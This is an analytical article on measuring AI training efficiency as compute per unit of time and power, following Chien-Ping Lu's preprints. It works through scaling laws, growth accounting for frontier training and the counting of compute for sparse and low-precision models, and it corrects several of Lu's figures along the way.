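# Measuring AI Training Efficiency as Compute per Unit of Time and Power, and the Annual Rate at Which It Doubles

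## Training compute, energy and scaling laws

A language model acquires its abilities in training, when a cluster of chips processes a very large body of text and an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the text better. This requires chips, months of time and electricity. Training efficiency is the amount of computation a training run delivers per unit of energy. The efficiency-doubling rate, written γ (gamma), is the number of times training efficiency doubles in a year.

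Both ideas, in this form, come from two preprints by Chien-Ping Lu. In *The Race to Efficiency*, published in January 2025, Lu (2025) asked whether an organization should buy as many chips as it can now or fund research that gets more out of each chip later. Established AI scaling laws don't answer this question because they relate a model's quality to a fixed amount of computation and leave out time and electricity use, so Lu added both. Fourteen months later, in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) made the stronger claim stated in the title and changed the symbol for the rate from γ to β. This section uses γ throughout. Neither preprint fits γ to a series of real training runs, and Lu said in the first that the idea still needed thorough checking against real data.

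### Counting operations

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are written much like scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits scaled by a power of some base. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a FLOP as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Nearly all the FLOPs in training are multiplications and additions inside large matrix products. A petaFLOP (PFLOP) is 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The same letters often stand for a speed, operations per second, but here a FLOP is always an amount of computation.

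Nobody needs to watch the chips to estimate how many FLOPs a run takes. Two numbers nearly suffice: the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. A token is a word or piece of a word (about 1.4 tokens to the English word in one early dataset). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual argument, which goes like this:

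- In the forward pass the model predicts the next token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about 2N operations per token.
- In the backward pass the training software works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. That takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so another 4N.
- The total is 6N per token, and over the whole run C ≈ 6 × N × D.

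The estimate omits the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier ones in its context. This computation grows with the length of the context. For the model shapes Kaplan and colleagues used, the omitted share is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, or about 5% for a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested the 6ND shortcut, which multiplies parameters by training tokens by six, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They counted operations layer by layer for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their counts were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The shortcut is less accurate for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, where 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth below their fuller count of 6.3 × 10²³. An error of that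 size is tolerable for most purposes, and the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, accepts compute estimates within 30%. An example from those guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces, has 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same total that 6ND gives.

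### What training loss measures

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training loss is the average over many tokens. Lower loss is better. Researchers use natural logarithms and quote loss in nats per token (dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits). Losses are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way and predict the same kind of text.

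The loss is an average of logarithms, so exponentiating it makes it easier to interpret. Raschka, in *Perplexity what it means*, shows that exp(loss) is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. Its reciprocal, exp(−loss), is the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 nats.

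The projections in Lu's 2025 paper use a target loss of 0.68 nats per token, which Lu describes as about 50% prediction accuracy, meaning that the model gets the next token right roughly half the time. This is a mistake. A loss of 0.68 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is exp(−0.68) ≈ 0.51, whereas accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct. One figure caption is nearly right, since it refers to a token-prediction probability of 50%.

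Models with nearly the same loss can have very different accuracies. If a model gives every correct token a probability of exactly 0.51, no other token can have a higher probability, so its top guess is always right. Its accuracy is 100% and its loss is close to 0.68. Another model might be certain and correct on half the tokens, and on the rest give the correct token 0.26 and some wrong token 0.5. Its loss is also close to 0.68, but its accuracy is 50%. A loss of 0.68 is compatible with any accuracy from about 2% to 100%, because the loss on a token is at least 0.69 nats when the top guess is wrong and can be almost zero when it is right. The mistake doesn't affect Lu's equations, which use only the loss, but the 0.68 target doesn't measure how often a model is right.

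### Scaling laws with and without a floor

A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts loss from the resources that went into training. The simplest version is a power law in compute:

L = K · C^(−κ)

K is a constant and κ (kappa) is the scaling exponent, a small positive number. Every doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^(−κ). The other version adds a floor:

L = E_floor + K · C^(−κ)

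Here the power law applies only to the part of the loss above E_floor. The floor exists because even an ideal predictor, given all the preceding text, cannot always predict the next word with certainty.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that, to make the best use of a growing compute budget, developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion.

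The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws disagreed on how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, the 2020 law calls for a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as many tokens, while the 2022 law increases both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the 2022 law with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows because the fitted exponents for model size and data are almost equal.

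The floor came in with the second paper. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss as a sum of three terms,

L(N, D) = E_floor + A/N^α + B/D^β

where the second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite training. To get from there to a law in compute alone, fix C = 6ND and choose the N and D that minimize the sum. The best N and the best D both turn out to be powers of C, and the two penalties then shrink at the same rate. Together they collapse into a single term K · C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α + β).

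Kaplan and colleagues' formula had no floor. They saw no bend in their data, but wrote that the trends had to level off eventually because natural language has non-zero entropy. Lu's 2025 preprint bases its projections on the version without a floor, and Lu's 2026 preprint switches to the version with one.

Returns diminish steeply with or without a floor on the loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that under the 2020 law, whose exponent is about 0.05, halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. With a floor, the same increase halves only the excess above the floor. The paper also notes that Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, and interprets this as scaling even worse than a power law. A power law with a floor would also produce a bend like that, so the curve alone does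 not show whether the exponent is getting worse.

A scaling law based on compute alone assumes that the developer splits compute well between parameters and data. Lu acknowledges this assumption and calls the resulting curve a best case. Developers often have good reason to split compute differently. A small model takes less compute to run after training, which can justify training it far past the point where using the same compute on a larger model would have given better performance. At 20 tokens per parameter, a one-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10²³ FLOP as typical for models of that size trained on large datasets, which by 6ND means about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter.

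### Power, energy and two ways of saving them

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A watt is one joule per second, and energy is power multiplied by time, so a cluster that draws 1 megawatt (MW) for an hour uses 1 megawatt-hour. The power available at a site limits how many chips it can run at once, and the site's electricity bill grows with the energy they use.

Lu's example shows how time and power trade off. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in about 30.8 million GPU-hours on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour). That works out to 1,925 hours, or about 80 days. Lu supposes that the cluster might draw 16 MW at its peak. Running at that level for 80 days would use about 30,800 megawatt-hours, the same energy as an average of 3.5 MW over a full year, which is the figure Lu uses. Lu's efficiency measure divides compute by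 time × power, which is energy, so a short run at high power and a long run at low power have the same efficiency if their compute and energy match.

Mixture-of-experts models often come up in discussions of training compute per unit of time and power. These models replace some layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model uses only some of its parameters, called active parameters, for each token, so a model such as the Switch transformer can have 1.7 trillion parameters and still need relatively few operations per token.

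The other technique is low-precision arithmetic. A number format sets how many bits the chip uses for each number: 32 in FP32 (the traditional full-precision format), 16 in FP16 and BF16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Shorter numbers take less memory and less circuitry to multiply, so a chip can process more of them per second and per joule, but it rounds them more coarsely.

Both techniques make it less obvious what the C in a scaling law should count. Lu counts every parameter, active or not, ignores the number format, and calls the result logical compute. Any saving from either technique therefore has to appear as less time or less power.

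### Converting between rates of improvement

Writers report progress in at least three ways: as a yearly factor ("three times a year"), as a doubling time ("every 16 months") or as doublings per year. γ is the last of these. If something improves by some factor over some number of years, then

rate = log₂(factor) / years

which is also the formula Lu gives for calibrating the rate. The doubling time in years is 1 divided by the rate, and the yearly factor is 2 raised to the power of the rate.

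| Improvement | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 1.40 | 24.7 months | 0.49 |
| Moore's law | 1.41 | 24 months | 0.50 |
| Doubling every 16 months | 1.68 | 16 months | 0.75 |
| Tripling every year | 3.00 | 7.6 months | 1.58 |
| Three doublings a year | 8.00 | 4 months | 3.00 |

Lu's reference point is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years, or 0.5 doublings per year. The comparison is loose because transistor density is not a measure of efficiency. Chips became much more efficient because, for decades, Moore's law was accompanied by Dennard scaling, which kept power use in check as transistors shrank. By 2026 Lu was presenting Moore's law mainly as a shared expectation that guided an industry's investment, and conceded that AI has no single accepted pace of this kind.

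The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. Lu describes a scenario in the 2025 paper with γ = 3.0 as "tripling annually", but γ counts doublings per year, so γ = 3.0 means an eightfold increase each year. Tripling annually corresponds to a γ of about 1.58. Over five years, an eightfold annual increase multiplies efficiency by about 33,000, while annual tripling multiplies it by 243.

Doublings per year are convenient because they can be added, while growth factors have to be multiplied. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning, that training compute was growing 4× a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by about 3× a year. The combined growth is 12× a year, or 3.58 doublings, with 2 from compute and 1.58 from algorithms. Algorithms therefore account for 44% of the doublings, close to the "about 40%" that Forethought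 gives.

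## Efficiency as compute divided by time and power

Lu's measure of training efficiency is a single division:

E = C / (P × T)

C is the run's logical compute, T is its duration and P is its average power draw. Counting C for models that are sparse or use short number formats is a separate problem. Lu's 2026 preprint gives E in FLOP per joule. The 2025 preprint uses "PFLOP/yr/MW", which means petaFLOPs per megawatt-year of energy, though it looks like a speed. One PFLOP per megawatt-year is about 32 FLOP per joule.

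Epoch AI lists the training compute of Llama 3 405B as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the cluster drew 16 MW for all 1,925 hours of training, as Lu assumes, it used about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ joules, and E was about 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. But Epoch AI estimates the power draw at 22 MW, which would make E 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, or 27% lower.

### Why no observation can refute the equation

Engineers calculate E from compute, power and time rather than measuring it directly, so multiplying E by power and time always returns the compute. If the two sides differ, someone has measured something wrongly or mixed figures from different runs. The equation is an accounting identity, which means it is true by definition. It splits compute into factors but doesn't show what causes what.

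Some finer splits are identities too. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the rate of model operations a run achieves, as a share of the chips' advertised peak. Lu's 2026 preprint relates it to efficiency, and rearranging that relation gives

E = MFU × (peak operations per second / power)

so efficiency is the advertised number of operations per joule, times the share of it that the run actually gets. Lu prefers to divide by energy because a vendor's peak figure depends on the number format and the conditions under which the vendor reports it.

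Lu also writes E as roughly the product of four terms, one each for silicon, number formats, model architecture and systems software. Lu calls this product heuristic because the terms interact strongly. It isn't an identity, since Lu doesn't define the terms tightly enough to guarantee that they multiply to E.

The empirical content is in how people measure each factor and in any claim about how a factor changes. For example, the claim that training efficiency doubles every two years could be false, and so could Lu's assumption, used to project compute forward, that the power that goes into training stays constant.

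A cluster's power draw varies during a training run, so calculating efficiency as compute divided by time and power requires the average draw. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) defines this average as the integral of power over time, which is the energy used, divided by the run's duration. Published figures are often peaks instead. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for EPRI, an American non-profit energy research institute, counts the peak capacity of the whole data center, including cooling, and notes that a 100 MW site is unlikely to draw 100 MW around the clock.

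Using peak power instead of average power may not affect growth rates. If average power were always 70% of peak, every efficiency calculated from the peak would be 30% too low, but this constant factor would cancel in the ratio of one year's efficiency to another's. If the percentage changed over the years, the growth rate would be wrong too.

### What a speed-up is worth

Take two runs with the same compute. The ratio of their energies is

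energy₂ / energy₁ = (P₂ / P₁) × (T₂ / T₁)

and the gain in efficiency is the inverse of this, which is the speed-up divided by the power ratio. Halving the time halves the energy only if the power stays the same. Often it doesn't: *Power-Capping Metric Evaluation for Improving Energy Efficiency in HPC Applications* (2025) warns programmers of large scientific computers that higher performance can come at the cost of higher power.

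When only the software changes, the speed-up is usually a decent guide to the energy saved. In *The Green Side of the Lua*, Brandão, Matos and colleagues (2026) compared a fast compiler for the programming language Lua, LuaJIT 2.0.4, with 17 versions of the standard interpreter on a laptop. The compiler was 12.8 times as fast as the slowest version but drew 7.2% more power while running, so it used 11.9 times less energy. Across all 17 comparisons, it drew between 2.4% and 7.2% more power. Estimating the energy savings from run time alone would therefore have overstated them slightly.

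According to Zoubeirou a Mayaki, when a run is spread over N GPUs, a speed-up can stand in for an energy saving if the workload stays fixed, average power changes slowly, and changes in time outweigh changes in power. Efficiency is then proportional to S/N, where S is the speed-up over a single GPU. That formula follows only if the power that changes slowly is the power per GPU, since N GPUs together draw about N times as much as one. The paper also fits a curve for data-parallel training, in which each GPU processes different batches of data and the GPUs then synchronize. On that curve, 64 GPUs are about 33 times as fast as one and use nearly twice the energy, so efficiency almost halves.

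An old training run would finish faster on a new cluster because the chips are better and there are many more of them. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3's two-week training run would take under 2 hours on Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, a speed-up of at least 168 times. Epoch AI's table of training runs puts GPT-3's original power draw at 4.8 MW. Colossus had a peak capacity of around 150 MW with 100,000 chips, and EPRI expected it to draw 300 MW after it doubled in size. That is 31 times GPT-3's power draw at the original size and 63 times at the doubled size, so a run of exactly 2 hours would use 5.4 or 2.7 times less energy than GPT-3's did, respectively. These numbers are rough, but at either size most of the speed-up comes from using more power.

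### The B200 and the H100

The H100 and its successor, the B200, are two Nvidia chips, and comparing them shows how much the rule matters for new hardware. EPRI gives these figures:

- The H100 has a thermal design power of 700 W and the B200 has one of 1,000 W. Thermal design power is the amount of heat a chip's cooling system has to handle, and it serves as a rough measure of the most power the chip can draw for long periods.
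- The B200 performs 127% more operations per second, so it is 2.27 times as fast.

The power ratio is 1,000/700 ≈ 1.43, so efficiency rises by a factor of 2.27/1.43 ≈ 1.59. A run that takes 100 days on H100s would take 44 days on the same number of B200s, assuming the same utilization and power overheads proportional to chip power. It would draw 43% more power but use only 63% as much energy.

The white paper reports an efficiency gain of 62%, but its inputs give 59%. A gain of 62% would be consistent with a power increase of 40%. The chips shipped about two years apart, so correcting the error only lowers the annual gain from 27% to 26%.

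Confusing speed with efficiency would cause a larger error. The 2.27-fold speed-up over two years equals 0.59 doublings a year, but the 1.59-fold efficiency gain equals only 0.33, so calculating γ from the speed-up would give a figure 77% too high. Nvidia has described the B200 as 25 times as efficient as the H100, but only for specific inference workloads (running a finished model). EPRI sets that figure aside because developers heavily optimize large training runs, which makes peak performance the better comparison.

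Lu takes a similar shortcut in the 2025 preprint when comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3 405B, dividing each model's logical compute by GPU-hours instead of energy. The ratio of the two results is a ratio of efficiencies only if the chips in both clusters drew the same power.

### Growth accounting for frontier training

The identity can also be applied to trends over years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

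log C = log E + log P + log T

The growth rate of compute equals the sum of the growth rates of efficiency, power and duration, when all are measured in doublings per year. Economists call this kind of breakdown "growth accounting."

EPRI's worked example is about frontier models, meaning those trained with the most compute at the time. Their compute grows 4× a year, training runs get 26% longer each year and chips get 40% more efficient. Dividing gives the growth in power:

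4 / 1.26 / 1.4 ≈ 2.27× a year

(It is a coincidence that the B200's speed-up is also 2.27.) In doublings per year, by arithmetic, this is

2.00 = 0.49 (efficiency) + 0.33 (duration) + 1.18 (power)

Power supplied 59% of the growth in compute, efficiency 24% and duration 17%.

So more than half the growth came from using more power, and about a quarter came from getting more computation out of each joule. Lu's projections, by contrast, hold power constant and attribute all the acceleration to efficiency. Lu's measure of efficiency is broader than the chip efficiency in EPRI's sum, since it also counts savings from sparse models and short number formats, but the frontier runs in EPRI's data still grew partly by using more power.

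EPRI calculated the 2.27× from the other three numbers, though, so the factors had to multiply to 4×. Checking the result requires a separate estimate of power growth. Epoch AI estimated the power draw of 45 frontier models released since 2010, mostly from their hardware, and found growth of 2.1× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9 to 2.2. With 2.1 in place of 2.27, the three factors multiply to 3.7× a year instead of 4×. EPRI attributes the mismatch to differences between the datasets, which seems right. The identity holds exactly for each run, but not necessarily for growth rates estimated from different sets of runs.

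How much power supplied also depends on the inputs. The 26% growth in duration is for notable models since 2010, a much wider group than the frontier. Among frontier models since 2018, EPRI reports about 50% a year. The 40% growth in chip efficiency comes from only nine widely used AI chips, and a larger sample of 47 gives 26%. Epoch AI also has a set of ten-year factors: hardware became 12 times as efficient, lower-precision number formats contributed another factor of 8, and runs became 4 times as long. Here is the split for each choice, with compute held at 4× a year and power as the remainder:

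| Inputs | Efficiency | Duration | Power | Power's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI's example (40% and 26% a year) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 1.18 | 59% |
| Same, with frontier durations (50% a year) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Same as EPRI's example, with the larger chip sample (26% a year) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 67% |
| Ten-year factors (96× and 4×) | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.14 | 57% |

Power is the largest term in every row, but it does not account for "more than half" when the durations of frontier models are used, and those are arguably the right durations for a statement about frontier training. It is safer to say that power accounted for about half or somewhat more.

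The rate for compute is uncertain too. According to a later summary from Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly 5× a year since 2020. Combined with EPRI's rates for efficiency and duration, that would have required power to grow 2.8× a year, well above hardware-based estimates. The Epoch AI and EPRI rates probably don't describe the same models and years.

EPRI's efficiency term also differs slightly from E, because it measures a chip's peak operations per second per watt, whereas E measures what a whole run achieves. The two grow at the same rate only if utilization and the share of power that goes to servers and cooling both stay constant. EPRI leaves these factors out for lack of evidence that they will change. Epoch AI, however, found that utilization rose slightly, by 1.1× a year, in the 22 models for which it had estimates. Counting that increase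 as efficiency rather than power would lower EPRI's remainder from 2.27× to 2.06×, close to the 2.1× that Epoch AI estimated from hardware. This may explain the gap between the two estimates, but the sample is small and the interval for the trend begins at 1.0, which would mean no growth.

### The same growth split by number of chips

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth of compute into factors that don't include power. In its data for frontier models, the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. Measured as shares of the logarithms, as above, about 40% of the growth came from more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips.

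The two splits fit together because a cluster's power is the number of chips multiplied by the power per chip. Epoch AI reports that power per GPU has grown by only a few percent a year, so nearly all the growth in power comes from buying more chips. (The step from H100 to B200 was much steeper than that, at about 20% a year.)

These three factors multiply to 3.65×, while Epoch AI's direct estimate for compute is 4.17×. The product is lower because many developers disclose only some of these numbers, so each trend comes from a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three numbers, multiplied them for each model and then fitted a trend, it got 4.27×, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate. This supports the view that differences between datasets also explain the mismatch in EPRI's figures.

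### Why the split does not identify causes

EPRI warns that the factors in the sum are not independent. If efficiency contributed twice its current 0.49 doublings a year, growth in power demand would not necessarily slow by another 0.49 doublings a year.

If chip efficiency improved by 1.96× a year instead of 1.4×, it would double twice as often. Power would then grow by only 1.62× a year if developers kept compute growing at 4×. If they instead kept expanding their power supply at 2.27× and used the better chips to train larger models, compute would grow by 5.6×. Both outcomes, and any in between, satisfy the identity. EPRI thinks the second response would be especially likely if a shortage of power is what limits training, but it sees companies' plans for much larger data centers as some evidence that power isn't the limit in the short term.

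Duration raises the same difficulty. Training runs can't keep getting longer at the old rate, since many already last around 100 days and developers want to release new models quickly. If runs stopped getting longer, power would have to grow 2.9× a year to keep compute growing at 4×. Developers might increase power that fast, or let compute growth slow to 3.2× a year. Epoch AI calls this an important uncertainty in its power forecast and leaves both responses open in a separate analysis of run lengths.

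EPRI has an argument for treating compute as the fixed quantity and power as the one that adjusts. Compute has grown at a steady rate for years while much else in the industry changed. There may be technical reasons for that pace, since larger runs need more data and more preliminary experiments, which take time to prepare. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on the industry's history and on engineering, not on the identity.

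Climate research has a well-known case of the same problem. The Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, writes carbon emissions as

emissions = population × (GDP / population) × (energy / GDP) × (emissions / energy)

Everything on the right cancels except emissions, so the equation is true of any country in any year. It is useful for bookkeeping and building scenarios. A long-standing criticism is that people treat the four factors as separate causes, although they affect one another. For example, rising incomes can change birth rates. An economy that needs less energy per unit of output may produce more because its energy costs are lower, so halving energy per unit of GDP does not necessarily halve emissions. EPRI has the same concern about better chips.

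A factor's presence in an identity is not evidence that it influences the result. For example, emissions equal the number of bicycles multiplied by emissions per bicycle, so a growth accountant could attribute a share of a rise in emissions to growth in the number of bicycles, even if bicycles had no influence on emissions.

The training identity has a physical basis, because chips convert energy into operations. Within a single run, where the chips, software and model are fixed, training for twice as long at the same power delivers twice the compute. Over several years, none of these is fixed. Developers choose their chips, cluster size and run length together, weighing the cost of each, and changing one gives them a reason to reconsider the others.

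## What counts as compute when a model is sparse or low-precision

Measuring compute per unit of energy requires deciding what to count as compute. The choice is fairly clear for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it has two parameter counts, total and active, which can differ by a factor of 18 or more.

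Lu's logical compute uses the total parameter count and ignores the number format. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its logical compute is therefore 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chips performed far fewer operations than that, most of them in FP8, and Lu records both savings as higher efficiency.

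Other researchers usually count active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses the active count as N in 6ND for mixture-of-experts models, and *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) measures a model's scale by its active parameters and operations per token. Counting only active parameters, training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

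### The case for counting everything

Lu mainly argues that using the active count confuses compute with efficiency. If a better architecture lets a model skip most of its arithmetic, and the skipped arithmetic is left out of C, then compute and energy shrink together and E hardly changes, so the model looks small rather than efficient. For example, DeepSeek-V3's active count is only about twice the 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that *UberWeb* lists for Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, yet DeepSeek-V3's benchmark scores are comparable to those of Llama 3 405B.

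Lu rejects two alternatives. The first is to count only active parameters or to discount low-precision operations. Lu argues that this conflates a model's full complexity with the savings in running it, which penalizes efficient architectures. The second is to use an "effective model size", a parameter count adjusted for the effects of sparsity or rounding. Clark and colleagues proposed one for mixture-of-experts models, and Kumar and colleagues did similar work on low precision. Lu objects that an effective size hides the full parameter space, since idle parameters still give the model capacity for generalization and future scaling.

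The first reply overstates the penalty. If C counts only active parameters, DeepSeek-V3's architecture adds nothing to E, but reaching a given loss with less compute still counts as algorithmic progress. Researchers can record the gain as part of E or as algorithmic progress, but not both. The reply about effective size is weaker, because spare capacity matters only if it lowers the loss, and effective size is an attempt to measure how much it does.

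### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3 405B

Lu illustrates the convention by comparing DeepSeek-V3 with the dense model Llama 3 405B and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 was about 17 times as efficient. The calculation uses GPU-hours in place of energy and contains two mistakes.

Lu gives Llama's token count as 2.0 trillion, but Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agree under 6ND. Lu's figure would make the compute about an eighth of that and would mean 5 tokens per parameter, in a model whose size Meta describes as roughly compute-optimal. Lu's figure may be for Llama 2, which *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey since revised to cover newer models, lists at 2 trillion tokens.

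The other mistake is in the powers of ten. Lu's inputs give a logical compute of 5.96 × 10¹⁰ PFLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.86 × 10⁹ PFLOP for Llama, but Lu's table lists 5.95 × 10¹⁵ and 4.86 × 10¹⁵. DeepSeek's figure is too high by a factor of 100,000 and Llama's by a factor of a million, so the errors don't cancel. The printed figures differ by a factor of only 1.22, and multiplying that by the ratio of GPU-hours (30.84 million to 2.224 million) gives the published ratio of 17. With the exponents corrected, the same inputs give 170.

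DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Lu rounds this to 2.78 million and multiplies by 0.8 to get H100-equivalent hours, without explaining the 0.8. An adjustment for chip speed is also wrong for a measure that divides by energy, which should account for differences in power draw instead. The table therefore gives each ratio with and without the 0.8 adjustment.

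| DeepSeek-V3's efficiency relative to Llama 3 405B | With Lu's chip adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lu's inputs, exponents corrected | 170 | 136 |
| Total parameters, 15.6 trillion Llama tokens | 22 | 17 |
| Active parameters, 15.6 trillion Llama tokens | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Models treated as equal in outcome | 14 | 11 |

The published 17 is thus close to the right answer under Lu's convention, but only because the two mistakes largely offset each other.

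The choice between total and active parameters matters much more than the precision of the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 671/37 ≈ 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, which accounts for the entire gap between 22 and 1.2. The chips, the hours and the finished model are the same in both rows.

Counting active parameters also shows why DeepSeek's pre-training took fewer GPU-hours than Llama's. DeepSeek's took 2.664 million GPU-hours, which works out to 343 trillion operations per second per chip. Llama's took 30.84 million, which works out to 341 trillion. The chips ran at almost the same rate, so DeepSeek needed fewer hours because its model needed 11.5 times fewer operations. The similar rates are a little surprising, since FP8 should in theory double the speed of the matrix arithmetic. Communication between experts may have offset much of that gain, as DeepSeek reserved 20 of the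 132 processor blocks on each chip for it.

Llama's hours may include more than productive pre-training. Meta's report gives speeds of 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per chip. At 400 trillion, the run would have taken about 26 million chip-hours. The remaining hours could have gone to interruptions or other stages of training. If those hours should be excluded, every ratio in the table is about 17% too high.

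The last row compares the GPU-hours that each model took, without using parameter counts, on the assumption that the models are equally good. DeepSeek's own tests make this a reasonable approximation. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.548 bits per byte and Llama 0.542 on the test portion of the Pile, a large collection of text. Lower is better, and measuring loss per byte allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most other benchmarks, including 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of mathematics problems, although DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and programming in its training text. The factor of 11 to 14 is the useful figure for someone who wants to know how much less hardware time a model of this quality took.

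### Operations that no chip performs

Logical compute for a sparse model includes operations the hardware never performs, so using it to calculate model FLOP utilization (MFU) can give a figure above 100%. Lu's 2026 preprint puts logical compute in the numerator of MFU, which for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,200 trillion operations per second per chip. Llama's 400 trillion at 41% utilization implies a BF16 peak of just under 1,000 trillion for the H100, and FP8 would at most double that. If the H800 has the same peak, DeepSeek's utilization was over 600% by the BF16 figure and over 300% by the FP8 one. The identity still holds, but MFU no longer measures the share of the hardware's capacity in use. Counting only active parameters gives a utilization of about 35% of the BF16 peak.

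The convention is harder to apply to a model with experts that it never uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, each with one shared expert that processes every token and 256 routed experts, of which the router picks 8 per token. The layer-by-layer figures in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) imply 44 million parameters per expert, so the routed experts hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

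Suppose DeepSeek had added another 256 experts to every layer and blocked the router from ever choosing them. The model would produce the same outputs, and training would take about the same energy, apart from the energy needed to store the extra parameters. But the unused experts would raise total parameters to 1,325 billion, and would raise both logical compute and measured efficiency by 97%. That is almost a doubling, which takes two years at the pace of Moore's law.

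Developers have no reason to build that model, except perhaps to score well on this measure. But they do add experts that the router uses, and those can improve a model. Whether the convention is reasonable in practice depends on how large the improvement is.

### Low precision is the easier case

A chip working in FP8 performs every operation, but with coarser rounding. The convention is therefore accurate for low precision to the extent that the rounding doesn't change the loss.

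The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares FP8 with BF16 training on two mixture-of-experts models, one of them about the size of the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2, with about a trillion training tokens. The loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. With the scaling exponent of 0.048 that Lu uses, a 0.25% difference in loss corresponds to about 5% of compute, so counting an FP8 operation as a full one would overstate compute by at most about that much, which is small next to a factor of 18.

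To get this result, DeepSeek kept the router, the attention operations and several other components in higher precision. It scaled numbers in small groups so that one unusually large value would not make the rounding of all the others less accurate. It also moved partial sums to FP32 at regular intervals, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up FP8 products. In a preliminary test with sums of 4,096 terms, that limit caused errors of up to nearly 2%.

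A less careful recipe, or a shorter format such as FP4, could raise the loss more, but logical compute would not change. Even a run in one-bit arithmetic would have the same logical compute as a run in FP32, however poor the resulting model.

### Are idle parameters worth as much as dense ones?

If total parameters are the right count, a mixture-of-experts model should match a dense model with the same total trained on the same text. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) report relevant experiments in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach it, counting only the operations each model performs. After training more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, they predicted that one design would have a leverage of over 7, and built it to test the prediction.

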